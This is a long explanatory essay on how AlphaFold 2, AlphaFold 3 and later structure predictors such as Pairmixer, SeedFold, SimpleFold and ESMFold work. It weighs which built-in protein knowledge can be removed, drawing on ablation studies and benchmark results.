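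According to Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026), no one had directly tested whether the triangles become more consistent before their paper, *Match and Correct*. They used OpenFold, an open-source reproduction of AlphaFold 2, and trained simple models to estimate distances from the pair table after each block. Across 552 proteins, violations of the triangle inequality peaked around blocks 6 to 10, fell until about block 20, rose to a second peak after block 30 and then fell again.

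When Khire and colleagues bypassed the triangle updates in more and more blocks, starting from the first, accuracy suddenly dropped at around block 30, near the start of the second decline. The timing fits the designers' intention, but it's weak evidence that the updates cause the improvement, because violations followed a similar course when the team randomly shuffled the distance errors among pairs of similar length. Shuffling produced many more violations, though, so the network's distances fit together better than chance would explain.

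### From the tables to a structure

The second part of the network, the *structure module*, uses the tables to compute the positions of atoms. It treats each amino acid as a rigid triangle of three backbone atoms. Each triangle has a *frame*, written T = (R, t), where R is its rotation and t is its position. A point with coordinates x in the amino acid's frame is at Rx + t in the shared coordinates.

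All the triangles start with the same position and orientation, and the module moves them in eight rounds. It does not have to keep the chain intact, so neighbouring triangles can drift apart while the structure takes shape. Jumper and colleagues call this a "residue gas". If the chain had to stay intact, moving one part would drag the rest along, and correcting several parts at once would be much harder.

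In each round, the amino acids exchange information through *invariant point attention*. Leaving out scaling constants, amino acid i weighs information from j according to the score

q_i · k_j + b_ij − w Σ_p ‖T_i u_ip − T_j v_jp‖².

The first term is the usual match between query and key, and b_ij comes from the pair table. For the last term, each amino acid produces several points in its own frame, u_ip as queries and v_jp as keys. The module converts them to shared coordinates and subtracts their squared distances, multiplied by a learned weight w. A pair of points 2 Å apart reduces the score by 4w, and a pair 10 Å apart reduces it by 100w. Nearby amino acids therefore tend to influence each other most.

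If the whole protein rotates, these points rotate with it and the distances between them stay the same, so the scores don't change (they are *invariant*). The module then moves each triangle relative to its own frame, which makes the update equivariant. Finally, small networks predict the angles of the side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids.

The main loss, *frame-aligned point error* (FAPE), uses the same frames. It compares the predicted and measured positions of every atom as seen from every amino acid:

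FAPE = average over k and i of min(10 Å, ‖T_k⁻¹x_i − T′_k⁻¹x′_i‖).

Here x_i is the predicted position of atom i, T_k⁻¹ converts it to coordinates relative to amino acid k, and primed symbols refer to the measured structure. Errors above 10 Å normally count as 10 Å.

In the earlier example, a protein has two correct halves joined at the wrong angle. Measured from any frame in the left half, the atoms in that half are correctly placed and those in the right half are not. If the halves are equal in size, half of the comparisons give an error of zero. The loss thus gives credit for each half, and the cap limits the penalty for the wrong angle. The loss can also distinguish a protein from its mirror image, a different molecule with the same distances between atoms.

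After the structure module finishes, AlphaFold 2 feeds the result back into the Evoformer and runs the network again, up to three more times. This step, which Jumper and colleagues call *recycling*, reuses the same weights and adds little training time. Hard proteins can need all this computation. The predicted structure of ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, changed several times and settled only near the end, while the network found an easier protein's shape within the first few blocks.

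### Which knowledge is built in

| Kind of knowledge | Supplied by the designers | Learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | The search for relatives, templates, a table with one row per sequence | Which changes matter and what they imply about contacts |
| Geometry | Triangle updates, frames, invariant point attention, FAPE | What the pair entries represent and how they limit each other |
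| Chemistry | Rigid groups of atoms, penalties for impossible bonds and overlaps, a final clean-up | Hydrogen bonds and how side chains pack together |

AlphaFold 2 has surprisingly little chemistry built in. Older physics-based programs added up terms for the forces between atoms, including hydrogen bonds, which stabilise much of a protein's structure. AlphaFold 2 has no term for hydrogen bonds, yet its predicted structures contain them in the right places. It also arranged the side chains around a zinc atom correctly in one CASP14 protein, although it does not predict the zinc itself.

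AlphaFold 2 uses a conventional model of atomic forces only in the final clean-up, which removes small errors such as badly stretched bonds but does not improve the GDT or LDDT score.

Other parts of AlphaFold 2 contain little or no knowledge of proteins. Attention, recycling, the task of restoring hidden items, and distillation (adding the network's own confident predictions to its training examples) all closely resemble methods used in language or image processing.

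### The CASP14 result

AlphaFold 2 won CASP14 in 2020 by a large margin, with a median GDT_TS of 92.4. For proteins with no detectable similarity to a known structure, Bouatta and colleagues give medians of about 40 for the best system in 2016, 58.9 for the first AlphaFold in 2018 and 87 for AlphaFold 2.

| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Median backbone error | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
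| Error over all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| Average TM-score | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Average TM-score, no similar known structure | 0.84 | 0.61 |

Both error measures exclude the worst-fitting 5% of amino acids. The TM-scores come from *Protein Structure Prediction*, which compared AlphaFold 2 with five other entries.

The CASP organisers judged AlphaFold 2's predictions competitive with experiment for about two-thirds of the targets. In *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) report that another group achieved a higher GDT_TS on only four targets. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that the results were so far ahead that one assessor, who did not yet know whose they were, said the group had either nearly solved the folding problem or cheated.

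AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on five targets. Three were parts of larger complexes, whose shapes depend on neighbours that weren't in the program's input. Laboratories had measured the other two by nuclear magnetic resonance. One of these proteins moves between shapes. For the second, the best predictions matched the raw measurements better than the official structure did.

DeepMind's researchers also helped the program by hand on a few targets, as described in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). The hardest was an RNA polymerase 2,180 amino acids long, far longer than the 256-amino-acid fragments used in training. The program predicted one of its nine domains (parts that fold separately) as almost unfolded. The team predicted several domains separately and supplied them as templates, which raised the average GDT_TS across the nine from 76.7 to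 85.4. After further training on fragments of 384 amino acids, the program scored 86.5 without manual help, so the intervention doesn't explain its lead.

Outeiral notes that most CASP14 groups prepared their inputs in much the same way, so having alignments does not by itself explain AlphaFold 2's win. The main advantage came from how its network used the alignments, and others could reproduce it. *OpenProteinSet* reports that on proteins from the 2022 round of CASP, OpenFold averaged a GDT_TS of 73.8 against AlphaFold 2's 74.6, though OpenFold's training data included predictions made by AlphaFold 2.

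John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem. *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph, August 2026) points out that this verdict covers one benchmark, not all of structural biology. Researchers still struggle to predict how proteins change shape and how other molecules bind to them, and Moult says such problems "certainly aren't fully solved yet".

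### What happened when the team removed parts

Jumper and colleagues used ablation to measure the importance of AlphaFold 2's parts. They trained versions of the network without a given part and compared each version's accuracy with the original's. The table lists the removals roughly from least to most harmful.

| Part removed | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Templates | Very small |
| Predicting a distogram as an extra training task | Small |
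| The full alignment (pair frequencies used instead) | Small |
| Invariant point attention | Small |
| Restoring hidden amino acids as a training task | Small on average, large for some short alignments |
| Recycling | Moderate |
| Triangle updates, together with other special features of the attention | Larger |
| Training the Evoformer on errors in the final structure | Larger |
| Invariant point attention and recycling together | Largest |

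Removing invariant point attention had only a small effect, which surprised many specialists. Without it, the network computed atom positions directly from the first row of the sequence table, in one fixed set of coordinates. AlQuraishi had thought this too crude to work. The result suggests that a network can work without built-in equivariance, which was among the most admired parts of the design.

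Removing both invariant point attention and recycling reduced accuracy more than any other change. Both refine a preliminary structure, so each can apparently compensate for much of the loss when the other is removed. AlQuraishi argues that invariant point attention is more efficient because its eight rounds are much smaller than recycling's three extra passes through the Evoformer. He also writes that removing recycling alone hardly matters. A reader of his essay objected that the published chart shows a clear loss, and the AlphaFold 2 paper's statement that recycling "contributes markedly to accuracy" supports the objection.

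The triangle result is harder to interpret. The test replaced the triangle updates with a more ordinary form of attention, but it also removed the pair table's influence on attention and the gates that control how much information passes. Those two removals may account for some of the lost accuracy.

The importance of end-to-end training is clearer. In the test without it, the Evoformer still learned from extra tasks such as predicting distances, but errors in the final structure no longer affected its weights. Removing end-to-end training, a general method with no built-in knowledge of proteins, caused one of the largest losses of accuracy in the study.

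### Evidence for and against the bitter lesson

AlphaFold 2 supports Sutton's thesis if it is compared with its predecessors. A trained network replaced Potts models, hand-built scoring of atomic forces and a separate folding stage. In 2008, CASP had set up a category for refining predicted structures, on the assumption that atomic accuracy would require some representation of physics. Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude that this assumption was probably wrong. No refinement method improved any model to the accuracy that AlphaFold 2 achieved directly.

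AlphaFold 2 counts against the thesis that general scaling beats built-in domain knowledge if it is compared with a general-purpose network. It has triangle updates, frames and a table of aligned sequences from related proteins, all of which a standard transformer lacks. Jumper and colleagues credit their physical and geometric design with making the network learn "far more efficiently from the limited data" in the Protein Data Bank. The project did not rely on exceptional computing power either. One training run took about 11 days on 128 TPU cores, while AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate its games. AlQuraishi had expected to find that DeepMind had used hardware to overcome difficulties, but he found careful engineering instead. He guessed that academic researchers would have needed at least five or six more years to get as far.

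Both sides describe the same change. Designers stopped specifying what a good protein looks like, the way Deep Blue's builders had specified what a good chess position looks like, and instead built a network that could easily combine the relevant information. This design has less built-in knowledge than earlier ones, but still a lot, and choosing that knowledge took experts.

The shortage of data also makes the case for built-in structure stronger here than in games. KataGo's knowledge of Go reduced its need for computing, which a rival could buy or wait for, while AlphaFold 2's design reduced its need for measured protein structures, which cheaper chips do not produce. A defender of Sutton can reply that sequences are plentiful and that a network might learn the same geometry from them, or from its own predictions. CASP14 could not test that reply because it compared complete systems that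 differed in many ways. AlphaFold 3 provided a partial test in 2024 by dropping the frames and invariant point attention, and later teams removed triangle attention as well.

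## AlphaFold 3's diffusion model and tests of what can be removed

DeepMind's tests of AlphaFold 2 had shown that the network lost little accuracy without invariant point attention. In AlphaFold 3 (2024), DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs acted on that result and removed it. They also removed the frames and the penalties for impossible bonds, but kept the triangle updates, which other groups have since tried removing.

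### What changed and why

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. This wider range gave the team a practical reason to drop some built-in knowledge. AlphaFold 2 describes every amino acid as a rigid triangle with a side chain attached, but a drug molecule has no such standard parts. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that extending the old description to molecules in general would have made the program considerably more complicated. AlphaFold 3 instead predicts the position of each atom directly.

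| Part | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned sequences | Processed in all 48 Evoformer blocks | Processed in 4 simpler blocks, then dropped |
| Main part of the network | Evoformer | Pairformer, also 48 blocks |
| Triangle updates | Yes | Yes |
| Output stage | Moves rigid triangles, using frames | Diffusion model that moves single atoms |
| Rotation | Equivariance built into the output stage | Random rotation of training examples |
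| Impossible geometry | Penalties in the loss | Penalties when ranking finished predictions |

The *Pairformer* works on the pair representation and a single list of vectors, one for each amino acid, each DNA or RNA unit, and each atom of a small molecule. It no longer takes the alignment as input, so information from related sequences reaches it only through the pair representation, where the four alignment blocks have stored it.

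AlphaFold 3 has a smaller alignment stage but is no less dependent on alignments. Its accuracy drops for proteins with few known relatives, much like that of AlphaFold-Multimer, the version of AlphaFold 2 that DeepMind trained on protein complexes.

### Building a structure out of noise

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. In training, every atom in a known structure is shifted by a random amount, and the network learns to predict the original positions. When the shifts are small, the overall shape is still visible and the network has to correct details such as bond lengths, but when they are large, it has to work out the rough arrangement of the whole complex from the pair table.

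To predict a new structure, the program starts with atoms in random positions and repeats four steps, which Qiang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Protenix-Mini+*, set out:

1. Centre the structure, then rotate and shift it at random.
2. Add some noise.
3. Have the network predict the noise-free positions.
4. Move the atoms part of the way towards that prediction.

If x is an atom's position after step 2 and x̂ is the predicted position, the last step is

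x(new) = x + η · (1 − σ(next)/σ) · (x̂ − x).

Here σ is the current noise level, σ(next) is the level after the step, and η is a constant, 1.5 in AlphaFold 3. Suppose the noise level falls from 10 to 8 and the atom is 20 Å from its predicted position. The atom moves 1.5 × 0.2 = 30% of the way, or 6 Å, and the network then predicts again from the new arrangement.

Programs of this kind typically take up to 200 such steps, but Qiang and colleagues, at the technology company ByteDance, found that far fewer can be enough. With η set to 1 and no added noise, two steps gave good backbones and fewer than ten gave reasonable side chains. AlphaFold 3's settings produced broken structures with fewer than ten steps. The formula may explain this, because a factor of 1.5 carries the atom past its predicted position as σ(next) approaches zero. The overshoot is tiny when there are many small steps, but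 it can ruin the structure when there are only a few.

Diffusion also removed the need for the carefully tuned penalties that AlphaFold 2 needed in training to discourage chemically unrealistic structures. Suppose a side chain could equally well point left or right. A network that must give one answer with the smallest average error will tend to put it in the middle, where no real side chain would be. A diffusion model can point it left in one prediction and right in the next, with realistic bonds each time.

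The network learned this local chemistry quickly. Its scores for structure within single chains came within 3% of their peak in the first 20,000 training steps, while the score for interfaces between proteins took 60,000.

### Learning that orientation doesn't matter

AlphaFold 2's structure module is equivariant by design, but AlphaFold 3's diffusion model is not. It works with ordinary x, y and z coordinates, so the accuracy of its predictions could in principle depend on which way the protein faces.

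The remedy is to rotate the training structures at random. The program makes 48 noisy, randomly rotated copies of each example for the diffusion model and rotates the correct answer to match. A network that did better in some orientations than in others would have a higher loss, so training pushes it towards treating them all alike. AlphaGo Zero's designers similarly trained it on all eight rotated and reflected versions of each Go position. AlphaFold 3's designers still had to supply knowledge of the symmetry, but they did so through the training data instead of the network's design.

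Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, measured how well this works. They rotate an input, run the network, and rotate the output back. An equivariant network gives the same result for every rotation. For any other network, the average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

total error = error of the average prediction + spread of the predictions around their average.

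Suppose the true value of a coordinate is 2, and two rotations give predictions of 5 and 7. The squared errors are 9 and 25, which average 17. The average prediction, 6, has a squared error of 16, and the spread of the predictions around it adds the remaining 1, so imperfect equivariance accounts for 1/17, or about 6%, of the loss.

The team, mostly from the biotechnology company Genentech, applied this measure to three networks. In each, the share of the loss due to imperfect equivariance fell to about 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, a small part of a normal training run. In a network that generates protein backbones, the drop came at about the same step with 200 training structures as with 225,000.

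The share then rose again in some cases. For the backbone network, which resembles AlphaFold 3, it was still about 6% at one noise level after a million steps. For a network that removes noise from images of drug-like molecules, it climbed back to between 5% and 10%. For the third network, which predicts the forces on atoms, it stayed below 1% when there was plenty of data. But this network is a weak test of learning from scratch, because everything except its last layer already uses quantities that don't change under rotation.

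Shen and colleagues argue that a small loss from imperfect symmetry can be worth accepting, because equivariant networks can run 10 to 100 times slower, partly because their code is less optimised. This is a good argument for AlphaFold 3's design, but it omits a possible benefit of equivariance. A network with built-in symmetry doesn't have to learn the same pattern in many orientations, so it might also make a better average prediction from the same data. The measure can't detect this benefit because it is calculated for one network at a time, so it doesn't rule out that equivariant networks improve faster with scale, for atomic forces or for other tasks.

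Some earlier work that Shen and colleagues cite is more favourable to built-in symmetry. Equivariant networks needed fewer weights on images wrapped around a sphere, and in other studies their loss fell with scale about as it did for ordinary networks. Shen and colleagues' own force network also became less equivariant late in training when it had only 500 or 5,000 examples, so learned symmetry may be less reliable when data is scarce.

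### Gains in accuracy

In all but one of the categories that Abramson and colleagues tested, AlphaFold 3 did substantially better than programs that specialise in a single kind of molecule or interaction. For small molecules, they used 428 protein complexes from the PoseBusters benchmark and counted a prediction as correct if the molecule was on average within 2 Å of its measured position. AlphaFold 3 easily beat Vina, a standard docking program that fits small molecules into a known protein structure, even though Vina used information from the measured complex that a researcher studying a new one would not have. AlphaFold 3 used only the protein's sequence and the small molecule's chemical formula.

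AlphaFold 3 also predicted single proteins and protein complexes more accurately than AlphaFold-Multimer. The improvement was large for antibodies bound to their targets. These complexes are hard to predict because the two partners have not evolved together long enough to leave matching changes in a sequence alignment.

On ten RNA molecules from the 2022 round of CASP, AlphaFold 3 beat the best fully automatic AI entry but not the best entry aided by human experts. Ten molecules are too few for a firm ranking, and the team did not report significance tests.

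Part of the success with antibodies came from extra computing at prediction time. AlphaFold 3 can generate many structures from different random seeds and rank them by its own confidence score. Its top-ranked antibody predictions were still improving at 1,000 seeds, while other kinds of complex gained much less. Generating and ranking many structures is a crude form of search, one of Sutton's two general methods, with the confidence score as the evaluation function.

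### New errors and how the team reduced them

AlphaFold 3 makes some errors that were rare or impossible under AlphaFold 2's design. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images, and a drug with the wrong handedness may not work. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts the wrong form even though its input includes a reference shape with the correct handedness. In one PoseBusters complex, it reversed the handedness of one centre in a sugar-like molecule and so predicted a different compound.

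The team dealt with handedness errors when ranking predictions. For each PoseBusters complex, the program made 25 predictions and divided the score of any with a handedness error by 100, so that it would be chosen only if the others were very bad. Even so, 4.4% of the chosen predictions had the wrong handedness.

Atoms in the predicted structures also sometimes overlap, and in the worst cases whole copies of a chain sit on top of each other. Penalizing overlaps when ranking predictions made them less common. Almost all the remaining overlaps were in complexes with more than 100 DNA or RNA units and more than 2,000 units in total.

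The most serious new problem was that the model invented structure. Many proteins have *disordered regions*, stretches of chain with no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 draws them as long, loose ribbons that a biologist can recognise at a glance. A diffusion model learns to produce realistic structures, so AlphaFold 3 tended to fold these regions into compact shapes that don't exist. It usually gave these shapes very low confidence, but they looked much more plausible than ribbons.

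To correct this, the team added structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer to the training data, so that AlphaFold 3 would learn to produce ribbons too. They also adjusted the ranking to favour predictions with more exposed surface. The extra training greatly reduced the problem. AlphaFold 3 therefore learned to handle disorder partly by copying the older program, which had more built-in structure.

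With these remedies, AlphaFold 3 still relies on some built-in chemical knowledge. The diffusion model learns most bond lengths and angles without special penalties, but the designers added code that checks its output for handedness and overlaps. Checking the output is easier than building the chemistry into the network, because the same check works on a finished structure of any molecule.

Many proteins change shape, and AlphaFold 3 still does not reproduce the range of shapes they take in a cell, even though different random seeds give different samples. For example, cereblon, a protein that some cancer drugs attach to, is open when nothing is bound to it and closed when a drug is, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases.

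### Dropping triangle attention

AlphaFold 3 kept the triangle updates, the part of its predecessor that required the most computation. Doubling the number of tokens (amino acids, DNA or RNA units, or single atoms) multiplies the computation they require by about eight, and the updates that use attention are slower than those that use multiplication.

Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues (2025), in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations*, tested whether the network needs both triangle multiplication and triangle attention. They started from Boltz-1, an open program built like AlphaFold 3, and replaced its Pairformer with a simpler design called Pairmixer. Each Pairmixer block has two triangle multiplications and a small network that processes each pair separately. It has no triangle attention and does not update the list of single tokens.

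They also trained a version whose main part is an ordinary transformer. After the alignment stage it has no triangle updates, and it changes the pair table only once, by adding information from the final list of single tokens. The largest models gave these results:

| Test | Pairformer | Pairmixer | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average LDDT, recent complexes | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Acceptable protein interfaces, recent complexes | 64% | 63% | 53% |
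| Acceptable protein interfaces, CASP 2022 | 64% | 52% | 34% |
| Acceptable antibody interfaces | 23% | 23% | 8% |
| Average LDDT, RNA alone | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Training time in GPU-days | 421 | 269 | 232 |

Pairmixer matched the Pairformer on most tests with about a third less training time. It also cut prediction time for a 2,048-token input from 1,000 seconds to 250.

The exception is the 2022 CASP interfaces, where Pairmixer trailed by 12 points. That set has only 14 complexes, so the gap amounts to fewer than two of them. But the small and medium versions of Pairmixer also trailed there, as did the large version earlier in its training, so the weakness may be real. The scores for recent complexes and CASP use the best of five predictions, which a user could not identify without the measured structure.

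Training length also matters. In a shorter test with a small Pairformer, removing triangle attention reduced LDDT from 0.74 to 0.70, and so did removing triangle multiplication. Pairmixer recovered the lost accuracy with more training. Triangle attention therefore seems to work like KataGo's Go features, which speed up learning but aren't essential to the final result. But it also slows every step, which cancels much of the benefit.

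Other tests support triangle multiplication less strongly than the paper's title suggests. When the team replaced it in a small Pairmixer with a simple average over each row and column of the pair table, LDDT fell only from 0.71 to 0.69. The share of good interfaces fell more, from 42% to 35%, so triangle multiplication seems to matter most for predicting how separate chains fit together.

The transformer's poor results are weaker evidence for refining the pair table in every block than they seem, because the comparison with the Pairformer was uneven. During the main stage of training, the large transformer did only about a thirtieth as much arithmetic as the Pairformer. The team trained the small and medium transformers for longer, to match the Pairformer's training time, and they still fell short. Increasing the transformer's depth from 12 layers to 48 raised its LDDT only from 0.68 to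 0.69, and the team did not try making it wider.

### A wider Pairformer and cheaper attention

The Pairformer's width turned out to matter. In *SeedFold*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025), also at ByteDance, compared several ways of enlarging a network like AlphaFold 3: doubling the number of Pairformer blocks, doubling the depth of the diffusion model, or widening the Pairformer by giving each entry in the pair table more numbers. AlphaFold 3 uses 128 numbers for each pair, as AlphaFold 2 did.

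Widening the pair table from 128 numbers to 256 brought the largest gain, and widening it to 512 brought a smaller one. Deepening the diffusion model helped least. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the pair table already determines most of the structure and that the diffusion model mainly converts it into coordinates. The widest network had 923 million weights instead of 432 million, and each training step took 2.5 times as long.

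SeedFold, the finished program, uses 512 numbers per pair and ordinary triangle attention. A second version, SeedFold-Linear, uses 384 numbers per pair and a form of attention that needs less computation. The table compares both with AlphaFold 3 on the FoldBench benchmark. The first row gives average LDDT, and the others give the share of successful predictions.

| Task | AlphaFold 3 | SeedFold | SeedFold-Linear |
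|---|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Protein with protein | 72.9% | 74.0% | 74.1% |
| Antibody with target | 47.9% | 53.2% | 46.9% |
| Protein with small molecule | 64.9% | 63.1% | 66.5% |
| Protein with RNA | 62.3% | 65.3% | 61.8% |
| Protein with DNA | 79.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% |

Neither version beats AlphaFold 3 at everything, and many of the differences are small. SeedFold's lead on antibodies, for instance, is about nine of 172 interfaces. SeedFold also trained on a far larger set of predicted structures, so its scores don't show the effect of the extra width alone.

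Zhou and colleagues wanted that extra data partly because AlphaFold 3's output stage has no built-in symmetry. They worried that a general-purpose transformer would generalise poorly from a small data set. Their evidence comes from image recognition, though, and they did not compare an equivariant output stage with an ordinary one.

*Linear attention* takes less computation than ordinary attention because it multiplies in a different order. For one row of a pair table with n tokens, ordinary attention computes all n² matches between queries and keys before it uses the values. Linear attention drops the step that makes each query's weights add up to 1 and applies a simple function to the queries and keys separately. The program can then multiply the keys by the values first, without computing the n² matches. With 1,000 tokens and vectors of 32 numbers, this takes about 31 times fewer multiplications.

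The third side of the triangle prevents the change of order because it adjusts each match separately. SeedFold-Linear makes this adjustment by multiplying every match by a learned gate. Its attention saves memory but still has to compute all the matches.

Protenix-Mini+, the program by Qiang and colleagues, does get the full saving. It adds up the adjustments for each token and includes only the totals in the queries and keys, so it loses the information about individual third sides. It also has 16 Pairformer blocks instead of 48, and one alignment block instead of four. These cuts and faster sampling made the program over 90% more efficient. They lowered LDDT by between 1% and 12% on interfaces, but by only about 3% on single proteins unlike those in the training data, so two-thirds of the Pairformer's blocks apparently contributed rather little to predicting single proteins.

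### SimpleFold uses only standard transformer blocks

Apple's researchers went furthest in removing built-in structure. *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program for single proteins with no alignment, no pair table, no triangle updates and no equivariant layers. The program consists of transformer blocks like those in image generators. A small group processes atoms, a large group processes amino acids, and another small group turns the result back into atoms. Like AlphaFold 3, the program is trained on randomly rotated structures instead of having equivariance built in.

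SimpleFold uses *flow matching*, a close relative of diffusion. For a true position x and a random position ε, the training program picks a time t between 0 and 1 and computes

x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·ε.

The network receives x_t and learns to predict the velocity, x − ε. If a coordinate's true value is 8 and the random value is −2, at t = 0.5 the network receives 3 and should predict 10. To predict a structure, the program starts from random positions at t = 0 and follows the predicted velocities, with a little added noise, until t = 1.

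Wang and colleagues compared average TM-scores on 70 proteins from CASP14 and on CAMEO22, an easier set of 183 proteins:

| Program | Source of evolutionary information | Triangle updates | CASP14 | CAMEO22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Alignment | Yes | 0.845 | 0.863 |
| ESMFold | Language model | Yes | 0.701 | 0.853 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | Language model | No | 0.720 | 0.837 |
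| SimpleFold, 1.6 billion | Language model | No | 0.712 | 0.835 |
| SimpleFold, 700 million | Language model | No | 0.680 | 0.829 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million | Language model | No | 0.611 | 0.803 |

ESMFold is the most informative comparison for SimpleFold. Both replace the alignment with ESM-2, a protein language model trained to fill in hidden amino acids in very large sets of sequences, but only ESMFold passes the result through a pair table with triangle updates. SimpleFold scored slightly lower on CAMEO22 and slightly higher on CASP14, though both had a median score of 0.792 on CASP14. A large enough transformer can apparently do about as well without triangle updates if it has a language model to draw on.

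SimpleFold reached 97% of AlphaFold 2's average on CAMEO22 but only 85% on CASP14. The missing triangle operations are only one possible cause of the gap, because AlphaFold 2 also uses an alignment and is trained to give a single best answer, which helps on tests with one correct structure. When other researchers retrained AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold with flow matching, AlphaFold 2's CASP14 score fell from 0.845 to 0.740, and ESMFold's fell from 0.701 to 0.627, well below SimpleFold's.

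Flow matching has an advantage for proteins that change shape. Wang and colleagues took proteins measured with and without a bound molecule and scored how well five predictions covered the two shapes. The largest SimpleFold averaged 0.893, ahead of the retrained AlphaFold 2 at 0.864. On proteins that switch between quite different folds, the two models scored nearly the same, with SimpleFold at 0.734 and AlphaFold 2 at 0.730.

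SimpleFold improved with size, as Sutton would expect. Going from 100 million to 3 billion weights raised its average by 0.109 on CASP14, the harder set, and by 0.034 on CAMEO22. But more than half of the CASP14 gain came in the first step, to 360 million weights. The last step, from 1.6 billion to 3 billion, added only 0.008, although the largest model also had about four times as much training data. The largest model's median on CASP14 was lower than the 1.6-billion model's. These results give little reason to expect that more weights alone would close the gap with AlphaFold 2.

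SimpleFold also has more knowledge of proteins behind it than a list of its layers suggests:

- **A structural loss.** Besides the error in velocity, training penalises errors in the distances between nearby atoms, as the LDDT score does. In the final stage of training, the weight of this penalty rises to five times its usual value as the structure nears completion.
- **Reference shapes.** A rule-based chemistry program works out a shape for each amino acid on its own. SimpleFold uses those coordinates to tell the atoms apart.
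- **Local grouping.** In the atom blocks, an atom exchanges information only with atoms of amino acids nearby in the chain. The designers also trained more often on nearly finished structures, because side chains need fine detail.
- **Other programs' predictions.** Nearly all its training structures came from AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, both of which use triangle updates.
- **A frozen language model.** Every version uses the 3-billion-weight ESM-2, which stays unchanged during training. Even the SimpleFold with 100 million weights therefore depends on a network 30 times its size.

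ESM-2 is a fairly general method, since it learns from raw sequences in much the same way that a language model learns from text. Using it moves much of the learning about evolution from the structure predictor to an earlier stage of training, where far more data is available.

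## Protein language models in place of alignments

SimpleFold needs no alignment because it uses the protein language model ESM-2. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 look up a protein's relatives for every prediction, whereas a language model processes relatives only during training and can later use only what its weights have retained. If that works as well as an alignment, designers no longer need to supply the sequence search, the table of aligned sequences or the network blocks that process the table.

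### How filling in gaps reveals contacts

During training, a program hides some of the amino acids in a sequence, and the network gives a probability to each of the twenty kinds at every hidden position. Yoo, in *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a set of seminar slides on a preprint with the same title, sets out the loss. For one sequence it is

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | visible amino acids),

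where the sum runs over the hidden positions and xᵢ is the amino acid that belongs at position i. A blind guess gives the right answer a probability of 0.05 and adds 3.0 to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.95 adds only 0.05.

In the protein family invented earlier, E at position 2 always went with K at position 7, and K with E. If the program hides position 2, a network that has learned only that E and K are equally common there can't get its average loss below 0.69. A network that also uses position 7 can get it close to zero. Training therefore pushes the network to connect the two positions, although nobody tells it that they touch, or even which sequences belong to the same family.

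These connections appear in the network's attention weights, and researchers can test how well they match real contacts. Yoo describes a test in which a simple statistical classifier uses the attention weights for each pair of positions to estimate the probability that the two touch. The classifier learns from 20 proteins of known structure and is then tested on 20,775 others. The test counts only pairs at least 24 places apart in the chain. For a protein of 200 amino acids, the score is the share of true contacts among the 200 pairs that the classifier rates most likely. Twenty proteins are far too few to teach a program how proteins fold, so most of the information must already be in the attention weights.

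### ESM-2 and ESMFold

Alex Rives's team, then at Meta, released ESM-2 in 2022, in sizes from 8 million to 15 billion weights. *GeoEPred* reports that ESM-2 was trained on about 65 million sequences, sampled from 43 million clusters of similar sequences. Sal Candido, one of the team's engineers, says in Benchling's *Behind the Model* that the team's earlier models, which date back to 2019, had supported only coarse predictions of a protein's fold. With ESM-2, the team could extract structures in atomic detail.

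ESMFold uses a protein language model in place of an alignment, and its second half comes largely from AlphaFold 2. This half passes the language model's output through 48 blocks of a simplified Evoformer and then through a structure module like AlphaFold's. The main simplification is that it omits attention down the columns of an alignment, because a single sequence has no other rows to compare.

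ESMFold's language model is self-supervised and needs no labels beyond the protein sequences. Its folding blocks, however, learned from measured structures and, according to *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies*, from about 13 million structures that AlphaFold had predicted. ESMFold is therefore not "an entirely self-supervised alternative to AlphaFold 2", as the science blogger amorehead (2026) calls it in *Self-supervising science*.

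ESMFold's main advantage was speed, which came from skipping the search for related proteins. Its developers used it to build a public atlas of roughly 800 million predicted structures, many for proteins from microbes never grown in a laboratory.

ESMFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, especially on harder proteins. In the SimpleFold comparison, its average TM-score was 0.010 lower on the easier CAMEO22 set and 0.144 lower on CASP14. The gap was likely larger on CASP14 because that set has more proteins from small or unusual families, for which ESM-2 had few training examples.

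ESMFold was also weak on antibodies. *AbTune* tested it on 763 of them and found larger errors than those reported for AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3. An antibody's binding end consists of a heavy chain and a light chain, and in 24.1% of cases ESMFold placed them so badly relative to each other that the structure failed the usual standard for an acceptable model.

### Learned folding or stored statistics?

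A language model that predicts contacts from one sequence could have learned something general about how chains fold, or it could have stored roughly the statistics that alignments would have supplied for thousands of protein families. These two possibilities lead to different expectations about how well it would predict contacts in proteins unlike any in its training data.

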